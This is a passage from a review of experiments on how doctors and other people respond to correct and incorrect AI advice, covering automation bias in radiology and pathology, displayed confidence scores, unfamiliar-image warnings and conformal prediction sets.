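| Right | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |

The participants found the examinations that the classifier got wrong easier than the others. Compared with their own earlier answers, right and wrong advice moved their accuracy in opposite directions, and the two changes differ by 18 points. A comparison of final answers alone, as in the mammography experiment, would show only a small difference between right and wrong advice, because the two accuracies are 62.6% and 57.5%. If all of Dratsch's radiologists received wrong advice on the same 12 mammograms, those mammograms could also have been harder or easier than the rest, and the 60-point gap would then overstate or understate the effect of the advice.

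The radiography figures also have weaknesses. Participants were right barely more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, perhaps because 40 of the 94 did the study on a mobile phone. Their first answers were about single images and their last were about whole examinations, so some of the improvement may come from having seen more images. Seeing more images would raise accuracy whether the classifier was right or wrong, so the 18-point difference is more trustworthy than either change alone.

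### The same scans with and without the software

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with commercial software and once without it, at least four weeks apart, so that differences in difficulty between scans would not affect the comparison. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something that was not an aneurysm, usually a loop in a vessel or the funnel-shaped start of a branch. Before the first session, the researchers showed the radiologists five correct marks from the software to build their trust.

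The three least experienced readers, who had at most a year in neuroradiology, rated the falsely marked spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the software and 21 times with it. The number of certainly clear ratings fell from 18 to 14 among the three moderately experienced readers, which chance could explain, and stayed at 19 among the three very experienced readers.

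The fall from 19 to 7 overstates the number of new errors, because a reader who moved from "certainly clear" to "probably clear" still made a correct diagnosis. The least experienced readers correctly cleared 66% of patients without an aneurysm, down from 81%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found 100% of the aneurysms, up from 69%. Because the condition is dangerous, many hospitals would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer aneurysms.

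Most of the ratings that rose with the software had been "certainly clear" without it, even though the marked structures are known lookalikes. The software's mark created doubt where the reader had none. Displaying uncertainty could have prevented this only if the software's confidence in its marks was low.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar split between judgement and action in a breast imaging simulation with trainee radiologists. Wrong AI estimates had no statistically significant effect on the trainees' BI-RADS categories but worsened their choices of what to do next, an effect that an experiment recording only the diagnosis would miss. In 19.4% of the cases in which trainees picked the right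 category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

Experts can make commission errors when software marks something falsely, and omission errors when it overlooks something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen's group in Nottingham, in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancer cases in which the tool had missed the cancer, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked slightly less with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This small change may not explain the whole drop in detection. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

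On the 14 cases with false marks, however, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because the tool gave each mark a score and displayed every mark above a low minimum. One normal mammogram had marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to call this woman back for more tests when they read the films alone, but only two did with the tool, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round. That alone would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and ruling it out would require a group that read the cases twice without the tool.

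### Time pressure and anchoring

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also tested whether wrong advice does more harm under time pressure. It used a real AI model that was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images. In each round, with or without the model, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

Experts made harmful switches in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. The researchers report that the countdown made those switches more severe, because the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

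The evidence that time pressure increases reliance is better. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen, and researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The pathology study used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

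A weight near 0.5 is not clearly a bias, because averaging two independent estimates is the best policy if they are equally good. The experts also became more accurate on average with the AI. Their error fell by 3.1 points under time pressure and by 1.8 points without time pressure, although the difference between these reductions was not significant. An expert who looks at an image again may also come closer to the true value, and therefore to a good AI estimate, even if the advice doesn't influence her. It is more worrying that the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though by less.

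In other fields, some experiments have found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, and others that they rely on it less. A countdown also only roughly reproduces the pressure in a clinic, which, as Rosbach and colleagues note, usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

### A diagnosis from written records

The images in these studies contain most of what the expert needs. A child's medical record is more complex, because the diagnosis depends on many observations scattered through the text. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real records each and asked whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, a tool underlined sentences that matched the official diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis based on how many criteria it had found. Its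 suggestion was wrong for two of the eight children in the study.

| Clinicians | Correct under right advice | Correct under wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fully trained | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The difference in pattern between trainees and fully trained experts is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence because it rests on a handful of decisions about two children. The results for one child, whom the researchers named River, show how unstable the numbers are. Among trainees, three of the four without the tool judged River correctly and neither of the two who received its wrong advice did, as automation bias would predict. Among the fully trained, neither of the two without the tool was correct, but two of the four who received the wrong advice were.

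The researchers had also mistakenly left a sentence in River's record stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested the opposite, and four of the six clinicians who used it gave the wrong answer, as did three of the six who worked without it. People can overlook decisive information in a long record even without automation, so attributing every error made under wrong advice to the tool can include errors they would have made anyway.

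The scoring adds another uncertainty, because the clinicians decided whether to refer a child but were scored against an expert's diagnosis. A clinician who refers a child with worrying signs may be acting sensibly even if the child turns out not to have autism.

The clinicians were no less confident when the tool's advice was wrong. On a scale where 1 means confident and 2 very confident, their confidence averaged 1.40 with wrong advice and 1.31 with right advice. Showing them the supporting sentences did not make them noticeably warier, possibly because underlining those sentences draws attention away from the ones the tool missed.

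### From the experiment to the clinic

In all of these experiments, the advice is wrong far more often than a useful medical system's would be, because the researchers would otherwise have too few errors to study.

| Source | Origin of the errors | Cases with wrong advice | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted | 12 of 40 | None |
| AuntMinnieEurope | Real output, altered | 30% | Same readers |
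| Kim and colleagues | Real software | 10 of 20 | Same readers |
| AuntMinnie | Real software | 28 of 60 | Same readers |
| Rainey and colleagues | Real classifier | 9 of 21 | Same readers |
| Leroy and colleagues | Real tool | 2 of 8 | Other clinicians |

The overall accuracy in such a study is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a clinic. Suppose right advice raises an expert's accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If the advice is wrong in 30% of cases, she loses 5.5 points on average. If it is wrong in 5%, she gains more than 3. The separate effects of right and wrong advice might carry over to the clinic, but even these could change with the error rate. Participants' trust fell during the radiography study, from around 4 out of 5 to a little over 3. A radiologist whose system errs once in fifty cases has less reason to grow wary, so she may be more likely to accept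 a wrong answer than the experiments suggest.

The stakes are also low in a simulation, since no patient suffers from a wrong answer, so people may check less than they would at work. But the legal worries that Kim's radiologists described are stronger at work, and they make a false mark harder to dismiss. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as suggesting hypotheses, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is. That seems right about the size, but there is better evidence that wrong advice does harm, because separate groups of researchers found harm when they compared readers with themselves on the same cases.

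In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 evaluations of AI systems that assist with decisions and found conflicting results. Even among systems that leave the same amount to the user, some evaluations found automation bias in domain experts and others did not. They suspect that differences between the tasks are responsible, and they criticise the field for using tasks without a realistic context and for testing too few of the intended users. If so, experts doing their ordinary work might resist bad advice better than these experiments suggest. Kim's results are consistent with that idea, since false marks on a familiar kind of scan did not change the ratings of three very experienced neuroradiologists overall. Dratsch's result fits less well, because very experienced radiologists who were also reading a familiar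 kind of image got fewer than half of the categories right under wrong advice.

### Who is most exposed

Most of the results suggest that wrong advice affects less experienced people the most. It lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among the students in the radiography study and by 4.3 points among the qualified radiographers. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced readers followed altered advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Among the pathology experts, reliance fell slightly with each step up in experience. But the groups are tiny, with five very experienced readers in one study, three in another and two in a third. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, found no significant difference in errors by experience.

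Part of this exposure may be reasonable. A novice's own evidence is weaker, so good advice should change her mind more often, and the novices in the aneurysm study gained the most from the software's correct marks. But a novice is also less able to recognise when the advice is wrong. Pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, whereas those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. An expert's confidence while using the AI is therefore a poor safeguard against wrong advice.

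Showing uncertainty should reduce the losses on wrong advice while keeping most of the gains on right advice, and a study must measure both effects to show this. RSNA includes displaying the probability of each output in its list of safeguards that might reduce automation bias. The heatmaps in Pesapane's study are a reason for caution about any such addition. They roughly halved the bias, but readers saw them only in the last of three sessions, when they had had the most practice. In the radiography study, a heatmap lowered accuracy on the abnormal examinations from about 66% to 58%.

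The radiography classifier displayed its confidence, but the experiment did not vary this confidence independently of the answer. The classifier classed one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

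## Experiments that show experts a probability or confidence score

An ideal test of whether a confidence score protects people from wrong advice would give one group a classifier's labels and another group the same labels with the scores. Experiments often make a different comparison, such as advice with a probability against no advice, or advice that sounds sure against advice that sounds unsure. Their results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to stated confidence than of whether stating it is better than leaving it out.

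### Early results

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI's predictions together with its confidence in each. According to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, participants trusted predictions more readily when the confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. But Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing the Unknown* that performance did not improve significantly. These results are compatible, because a person who distrusts a 55% prediction still has to find a better answer, and if the case is as hard for her as for the AI, her own guess may be no more accurate.

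*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) compared several ways of presenting an AI's output to doctors classifying images of skin lesions. Showing a probability for each possible diagnosis helped more than showing similar past images, and the least experienced doctors gained the most. A list of probabilities lets a doctor see which diagnosis came second, but wrong probabilities look as precise as correct ones. In the study, faulty advice misled doctors at every level of experience, including experts.

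Later results are mixed. Holstein and colleagues cite three experiments by Marusich and colleagues in which information about uncertainty significantly improved performance. They also cite a study of programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who highlighted parts of AI-written code. Highlighting the parts likely to contain an error made the programmers more efficient, but highlighting the parts the AI had been least certain about while writing did not.

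### Probabilities for 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues built their updating equation for an experiment that showed probabilities to practicing radiologists. They recruited 227, most of them through companies that supply remote readings to US hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability and, unless they had ruled it out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

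The experimenters varied whether each radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether she saw the patient's history, which gave four conditions. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the film. Before starting, each radiologist studied 50 example films with the AI's output, read how the AI's performance compared with that of other radiologists, and had to pass a quiz. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust is an unlikely explanation for the results.

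Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three designs because no single one could rule out every problem.

| Design | Radiologists | Task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Memory of earlier readings |
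| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then with it | A second look might help by itself |

What radiologists remembered from earlier sessions does not seem to have biased the results of the second design. Their estimates moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

The main analysis covers two findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung, such as pneumonia causes) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest. To compare the AI with the radiologists, the researchers calculated how often each gave a higher probability to a patient with the finding than to one without it. The AI did so 85% of the time and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided one reached 88%, so each contained information that the other lacked.

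The radiologists used the AI, since seeing its probabilities brought their estimates 18% closer to its own, on average. But it did not significantly reduce their average error, measured as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and a specialist panel's yes-or-no answer (counted as 1 or 0). Seeing the patient's history reduced this error by 4%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

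### Where the probabilities helped and where they hurt

In the average, gains in some cases roughly cancel losses in others. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, seeing that figure improved the radiologists' estimates. When the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it led them to make larger errors and more wrong treatment decisions. Too few patients had high AI probabilities to tell whether seeing those helps as much as seeing low ones.

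The pattern looks different when the films are sorted by the radiologists' own confidence. The AI helped radiologists when they had been unsure and hurt them when they had been confident that the finding was absent. So whether borderline cases improved depends on whether "borderline" means that the radiologist was unsure or that the AI's prediction was uncertain. The AI can give a confident prediction on a film the radiologist is unsure about, and the radiologist then gains from the advice, but radiologists tend to do worse with the advice when they are confident and the AI's prediction is uncertain.

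The earlier distinction between the likelihood ratio for all patients and the ratio for patients who look the same to the radiologist helps explain this. Agarwal and colleagues estimated both ratios for each reading and sorted the readings into three groups. In the table, a negative number means that seeing the AI's probability reduced the error.

| How the AI output should move her | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change for a Bayesian |
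|---|---|---|---|
| At least as far as independent evidence would | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| In the same direction, but less far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| In the opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by each group's share, add up to about +0.002, which is almost zero. In the last group, the error rose by 0.042, whereas a Bayesian would have reduced it by 0.085.

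This measure of error can penalise a correct update. Suppose that 14 of 100 similar patients have a finding. A radiologist who rightly moves from 10% to 14% for all of them increases her average error from 0.21 to 0.24, because her estimate moves further from 0 for the 86 patients without the finding. But a Bayesian would have improved in all three groups on the same measure, so the measure alone can't explain why the radiologists got worse. The result that treatment decisions got worse in the middle of the range also doesn't depend on this measure.

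### Estimating the weights

The selected model is the one described earlier, in which radiologists double-count shared evidence. Its estimates, 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, come from the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist read the same film with and without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried two models in which radiologists allow for the shared evidence. In one, which considered each finding by itself, b was 0.25 and d was 1.00. In the other, which also used the probabilities for the patient's other findings, b was 0.53 and d was 1.02. The size of b is therefore uncertain, but in all three models the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

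The evidence for double counting comes from how well the models fit. The selected model scored 3 on a statistic where higher values mean a worse fit, while the others scored 32 and 29. Underweighting alone also can't explain the harm in the middle of the AI's range. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, which is a reason for some caution.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and most of the benefit came from these reductions. The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that radiologists who worry about being sued for a missed finding might raise their estimates when the AI's figure is higher and otherwise leave them alone. That behavior can't account for the reductions.

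The weights also differed between radiologists, and 48% of them did better on average with the AI. Later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

A b of 0.26 indicates strong under-reliance on the AI, but it is unclear whether showing probabilities caused it, because every radiologist who saw the AI's output saw it in that form. Some might have followed the label "airspace opacity" more closely if it had appeared without a probability, with larger gains on easy films and more harm on others.

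### The ambiguous reference standard

The panel's answer matters most for films to which the AI gave mid-range probabilities, because specialists might be expected to disagree on those. The five panel members, all chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, read each film with the patient's history and gave a probability for each finding. A finding counted as present if their average was above 50%. If the five gave 90%, 80%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the average would be 52% and the finding would count as present, although three of the five thought it unlikely. A radiologist who moved from 60% to 45% after seeing the AI's output would then be scored as less accurate, perhaps wrongly.

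Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other standards. The first replaced the panel with the other participants, the second used the panel's average without converting it to yes or no, the third lowered the threshold from 50% to 30%, and the fourth kept only cases in which the panel's average differed clearly from 50%. The main pattern held each time, partly because the standards overlap. The alternative yes-or-no versions agreed with the original in at least 88.9% of cases.

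The check that keeps only clear cases is the most informative. It suggests that the AI's probability did harm even when the specialists largely agreed on the answer, so disputed labels can't be the whole explanation. But it leaves out borderline cases, meaning films on which competent experts disagree. The check that uses the panel's average includes them, but a better score there shows only that the radiologist moved closer to the average opinion, not whether she was right about the patient.

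All of these standards also come from people reading the same films. If the AI detected a faint opacity that every panellist overlooked, a radiologist who followed its advice would lose points. The researchers state that they measure agreement with the panel rather than the truth. Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

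### Dividing the films between radiologist and AI

If radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own so badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used only the AI's probability to calculate who should decide each case of possible airspace opacity: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing, and varied the cost of a missed finding.

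When a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time is worth more than the errors she prevents. When the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's output. Few cases are best decided by a radiologist who sees that output, because the AI does better alone when it gives a low probability, and the radiologist does better unaided when the probability is in the middle. Compared with having radiologists decide every case unaided, the most accurate way of dividing cases between them and the AI makes fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per case.

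The researchers used the observed performance of each option, so this result depends on how these radiologists behaved but not on the updating equation. Bayesian radiologists would need the AI's output most where the AI is uncertain, so once a missed finding costs more than $100, a much larger share of films should go to Bayesian radiologists with AI. Training that corrected the radiologists' errors would change the best division of films in the same direction, but the experiment didn't test such training.

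The calculation also treats one finding at a time, although a real report covers the whole film. A radiologist who still has to check the film for a lung nodule saves little time when the AI decides about the opacity. Radiologists might also behave differently once they know that a deferral system has removed the easy films. Even so, in this experiment a middling probability drew radiologists away from their own readings, which were often better. This contradicts the common assumption that a middling probability will alert radiologists and let them rely on their own readings.

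### High confidence in wrong answers

Experts may under-use an AI on average and still follow it too readily when it reports high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues tested this with 184 adults from the general public, who each solved 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The simulated AI got 50% of the puzzles right, compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study.

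In the main result from Fregosi and colleagues, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 points when it was "miscalibrated". The 20-point gain is not an estimate of the benefit that a hospital could expect from a calibrated classifier, because calibration is a property of a large set of predictions and the study assigned it to single puzzles. Eight puzzles counted as calibrated because the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Seven counted as miscalibrated because the advice was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence.

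By this definition, even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives some miscalibrated answers. Of 100 answers with 90% confidence, ten should be wrong, and all ten would count as miscalibrated. To give only "calibrated" answers, a classifier would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones without error. The label therefore depends partly on whether the advice was right. A person who follows high-confidence advice and ignores low-confidence advice will do well on the calibrated puzzles and badly on the miscalibrated ones because of how the experimenters sorted the puzzles.

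The results by confidence level are more useful. The automation bias index in the table compares how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The conservatism index compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they corrected it. Both are ratios of odds, and a higher number means a worse result.

| Stated confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism |
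|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Wrong advice misled people more when it came with high confidence than with medium or low confidence. The paper also reports an automation bias of 0.46 for miscalibrated advice and 0.14 for calibrated advice. This second comparison uses the same answers, and wrong advice was miscalibrated exactly when its confidence was high, so it adds no separate support.

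People often rejected correct advice when the AI expressed low confidence, so under-reliance rose sharply. Medium confidence seems to have been a reasonable compromise, with little automation bias and some improvement in accuracy. These results don't cover borderline cases, because every puzzle had one correct answer that a careful person could find.

The finding about high confidence is firmer than the one about calibration, but it rests on at most seven puzzles where wrong advice came with high confidence, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. If those puzzles happened to have an especially tempting wrong answer, people would have switched to it more often whatever the AI's stated confidence. In the table, wrong advice misled people slightly more with low confidence than with medium confidence, which may reflect such differences between puzzles or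 just chance. Adding more participants would not solve this problem, but giving the same advice with high confidence to some people and low confidence to others would.

Some researchers have suggested exaggerating an AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), whom Fregosi and colleagues discuss, found that people sometimes did better when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This is plausible if people give advice too little weight, as Agarwal's radiologists did. But exaggeration would also make wrong answers look more confident, and confident wrong answers misled people most in the puzzle experiment. It would also leave a doctor without a number she could use to explain her decision to a patient.

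### Confidence in the adviser

People can also learn how reliable an adviser is in general without seeing a score for each case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

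The experimenters called the advice "high confidence" when they told participants that the adviser had been extensively tested on the task, and "low confidence" when they said it was still in testing. They chose whether the advice would be right or wrong independently of this description, so participants who reasonably gave more weight to the well-tested adviser couldn't become more accurate by doing so.

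Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with high-confidence advice and 4.6% with low-confidence advice. The public did so in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, so the confidence description barely affected them. In the paper's summary statistics, the overall switching rate is about twice as high as these rates, so the differences between groups and conditions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets.

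Kahn and colleagues measured accuracy only in the five easier rounds. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice, they estimated that the public followed wrong AI advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. They think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, and took part three years later. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

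The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, which would be serious under-reliance, but this figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about four in nine of these came with AI advice, which gives roughly 524 advised rounds in total. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. A cadet who had identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer would then count as having rejected right advice.

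The harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, were the closest thing to borderline cases. The accuracy analysis excludes them because participants could not always check the advice against what they saw. This is a fair way to isolate automation bias, but knowing an adviser's reliability would be most useful in those rounds. The analysis also combines high- and low-confidence advice, so it doesn't show whether the cadets' attention to testing made them more likely to follow a well-tested adviser's mistakes.

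### Ranges and reasons for doubt

Each score can also come with a reason for the uncertainty, either that the case is ambiguous or that the classifier was trained on too few similar cases. Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to these two reasons. In the first of their two experiments, 80 US adults each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's estimate as a price range, and could then revise their own. The experimenters told half the participants that the AI's uncertainty came from natural variation in prices, and the other half that it came from the AI's limited knowledge of similar houses. All participants had to pass a test on the explanation they received.

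The ranges extended from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's central estimate. The researchers measured reliance as weight of advice, counting the middle of the range as the AI's estimate. The table shows approximate values calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model.

| Range and stated reason | First estimate outside the range | First estimate inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| ±10%, natural variation | 0.84 | 0.31 |
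| ±90%, natural variation | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| ±10%, limited knowledge | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| ±90%, limited knowledge | 0.42 | 0.24 |

People whose first estimate was outside the range relied on the AI less when the range was wider. This was sensible, because the experimenters had centered wider ranges further from the true price. The weight of advice can't show whether people reduced their reliance by the right amount, because that depends on how accurate their own estimates were.

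Reliance fell faster when the stated reason was limited knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each person also heard about only one source of uncertainty, so they had nothing to compare it with. The result is therefore not good evidence that a label naming the source changes what people do, but it doesn't show that they are unable to use the distinction.

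Another drawback of a wide range is that almost everyone's estimate falls inside it. If the AI's central estimate is $500,000, a range of 90% either side runs from $50,000 to $950,000. People who had guessed $300,000 and $800,000 could both take that as support for their estimates. In the experiment, people whose estimates were inside the range moved only a quarter to a third of the way towards its middle, whatever its width. With a wide range they were probably right not to move far, because the middle was a poor guide. The danger is that they also become more confident, although the advice has given them hardly any reason to.

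### High scores on unfamiliar images

A confidence score can be unreliable when the classifier wasn't trained on that kind of image. The films in Agarwal's experiment came from Stanford, as did the AI's training films, so few of them would have been of a new kind. A classifier used in another hospital may have to score images from new scanners, or images that show implants or rare diseases missing from its training data.

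Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026), in *PolypSAM-Open*, adapted a general medical imaging model for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The model outlines polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous. They tested it on 590 images of endoscopy instruments, such as forceps and the wire loops that remove polyps. The model had never seen an instrument during training, and it often outlined them as if they were polyps.

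A useful warning system would give images of instruments a higher unfamiliarity score than images of polyps. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen instrument image got a higher score than a randomly chosen polyp image. A perfect system would reach 100%, and guessing would reach 50%. The adapted model reached 43%, so it rated instruments as more familiar than the polyps it had trained on slightly more often than not.

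This can happen because the model was trained on images of polyps against the bowel wall, to decide which parts of each image belonged to the polyp. A clear boundary makes that decision easier. A metal instrument has sharper edges than most polyps, so the model can separate it from the background with high confidence. That confidence applies only to the choice between polyp and background for each part of the image. The endoscopist would also need to know whether the object is of a kind the model was trained on. Better calibration on images of polyps would not help, because those images contain no information about instruments.

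Hasan and colleagues then built a version that measures familiarity directly. It summarises each image as 64 numbers and calculates how far they are from the average for polyps. During training, they replaced 15% of the polyp images with random noise and taught the model to place polyps close together and noise far away. They used no images of instruments in this training. The table compares four ways of using the improved model to score unfamiliarity.

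| Score | Instrument ranked as less familiar than a polyp |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 51% |
| Spread of the probabilities (entropy) | 52% |
| Strength of the model's raw output (energy) | 68% |
| Distance from the average polyp | 95% |

The first two scores, the closest to what a confidence display would show, were no better than guessing. The model contained the information needed to recognise most instruments, but that information was missing from the probabilities. Designers may therefore need to show endoscopists a separate warning about unfamiliar images alongside the confidence score.

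The test was probably easy. The instruments and polyps came from different collections of images, so the model may have picked up other differences between the collections, such as how the images were recorded. Instruments also look very different from polyps, and an endoscopist would recognise one immediately. A rare type of growth could look much more like an ordinary polyp and so produce no warning, even though the endoscopist would need the warning more.

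The warning also has to be rare enough for people to take it seriously. With the threshold set so that 5% of polyp images triggered a false warning, the model flagged 79% of the instruments. Suppose the software outlines 1,000 objects in a clinic, of which 950 are polyps and 50 are instruments. The model would correctly flag about 40 instruments and wrongly flag about 48 polyps. More than half of the warnings would be false, and an endoscopist who learned to dismiss the warnings would lose the protection they were meant to give. Hasan and colleagues tested only the model, so we don't know how endoscopists would respond to its warnings.

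## Experiments that show a set of possible labels

Designers usually build prediction sets with conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into lists of labels that contain the correct label at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which needs only a trained classifier and a batch of past cases the classifier has not seen.

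### How conformal prediction builds a set

In this invented example, a hospital wants sets of diagnoses that include the true one for 90% of its chest films. Its classifier divides probability among pneumonia, atelectasis and fluid around the lung. The hospital collects 19 films with known diagnoses and follows three steps.

1. For each film, it subtracts the probability of the true diagnosis from 1. If a patient had pneumonia and the classifier gave pneumonia 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the classifier gave the truth a low probability.
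2. It sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as its cut-off. The position comes from (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.
3. For a new film, it scores every label as if that label were true and keeps those that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, the hospital keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Film | Pneumonia | Atelectasis | Fluid | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
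| Clear | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Pneumonia |
| Borderline | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 | Pneumonia, atelectasis or fluid |

On the borderline film, the third label barely meets the threshold for inclusion, so the radiologist sees every label the classifier can assign. The radiologist learns only that the classifier could not rule any of them out.

The 90% comes from ranking the new film's score for its true diagnosis among the other 19. If the film comes from the same stream of patients, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In the lowest 18, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. The 90% holds even if the classifier is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, though a poor classifier produces longer sets. It can fail if new cases differ from the old ones, for example because of a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

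Nineteen films are enough to calculate a cut-off, but too few for a hospital to rely on it. The 90% coverage is an average over all the batches of 19 films the hospital might have collected, and about one batch in twelve would give a cut-off that covers fewer than 80% of future films. With 999 films, the coverage would almost always be between 87% and 93%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any batch size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use batches that are too small.

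### An average over easy and hard cases

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 films are easy and 200 are hard, and that the sets contain the true diagnosis for 96% of the easy films and 66% of the hard ones. The sets then contain the true diagnosis for 768 easy films and 132 hard ones, which is 900 of the 1,000, or 90%. A radiologist who reads "90% coverage" beside a hard film may think that the set has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis, when the chance for hard films is only 66%.

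Specialists make this mistake too. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) states that a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D has one of the two with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues compare such readings to a common misunderstanding of confidence intervals and note that some applied papers wrongly describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

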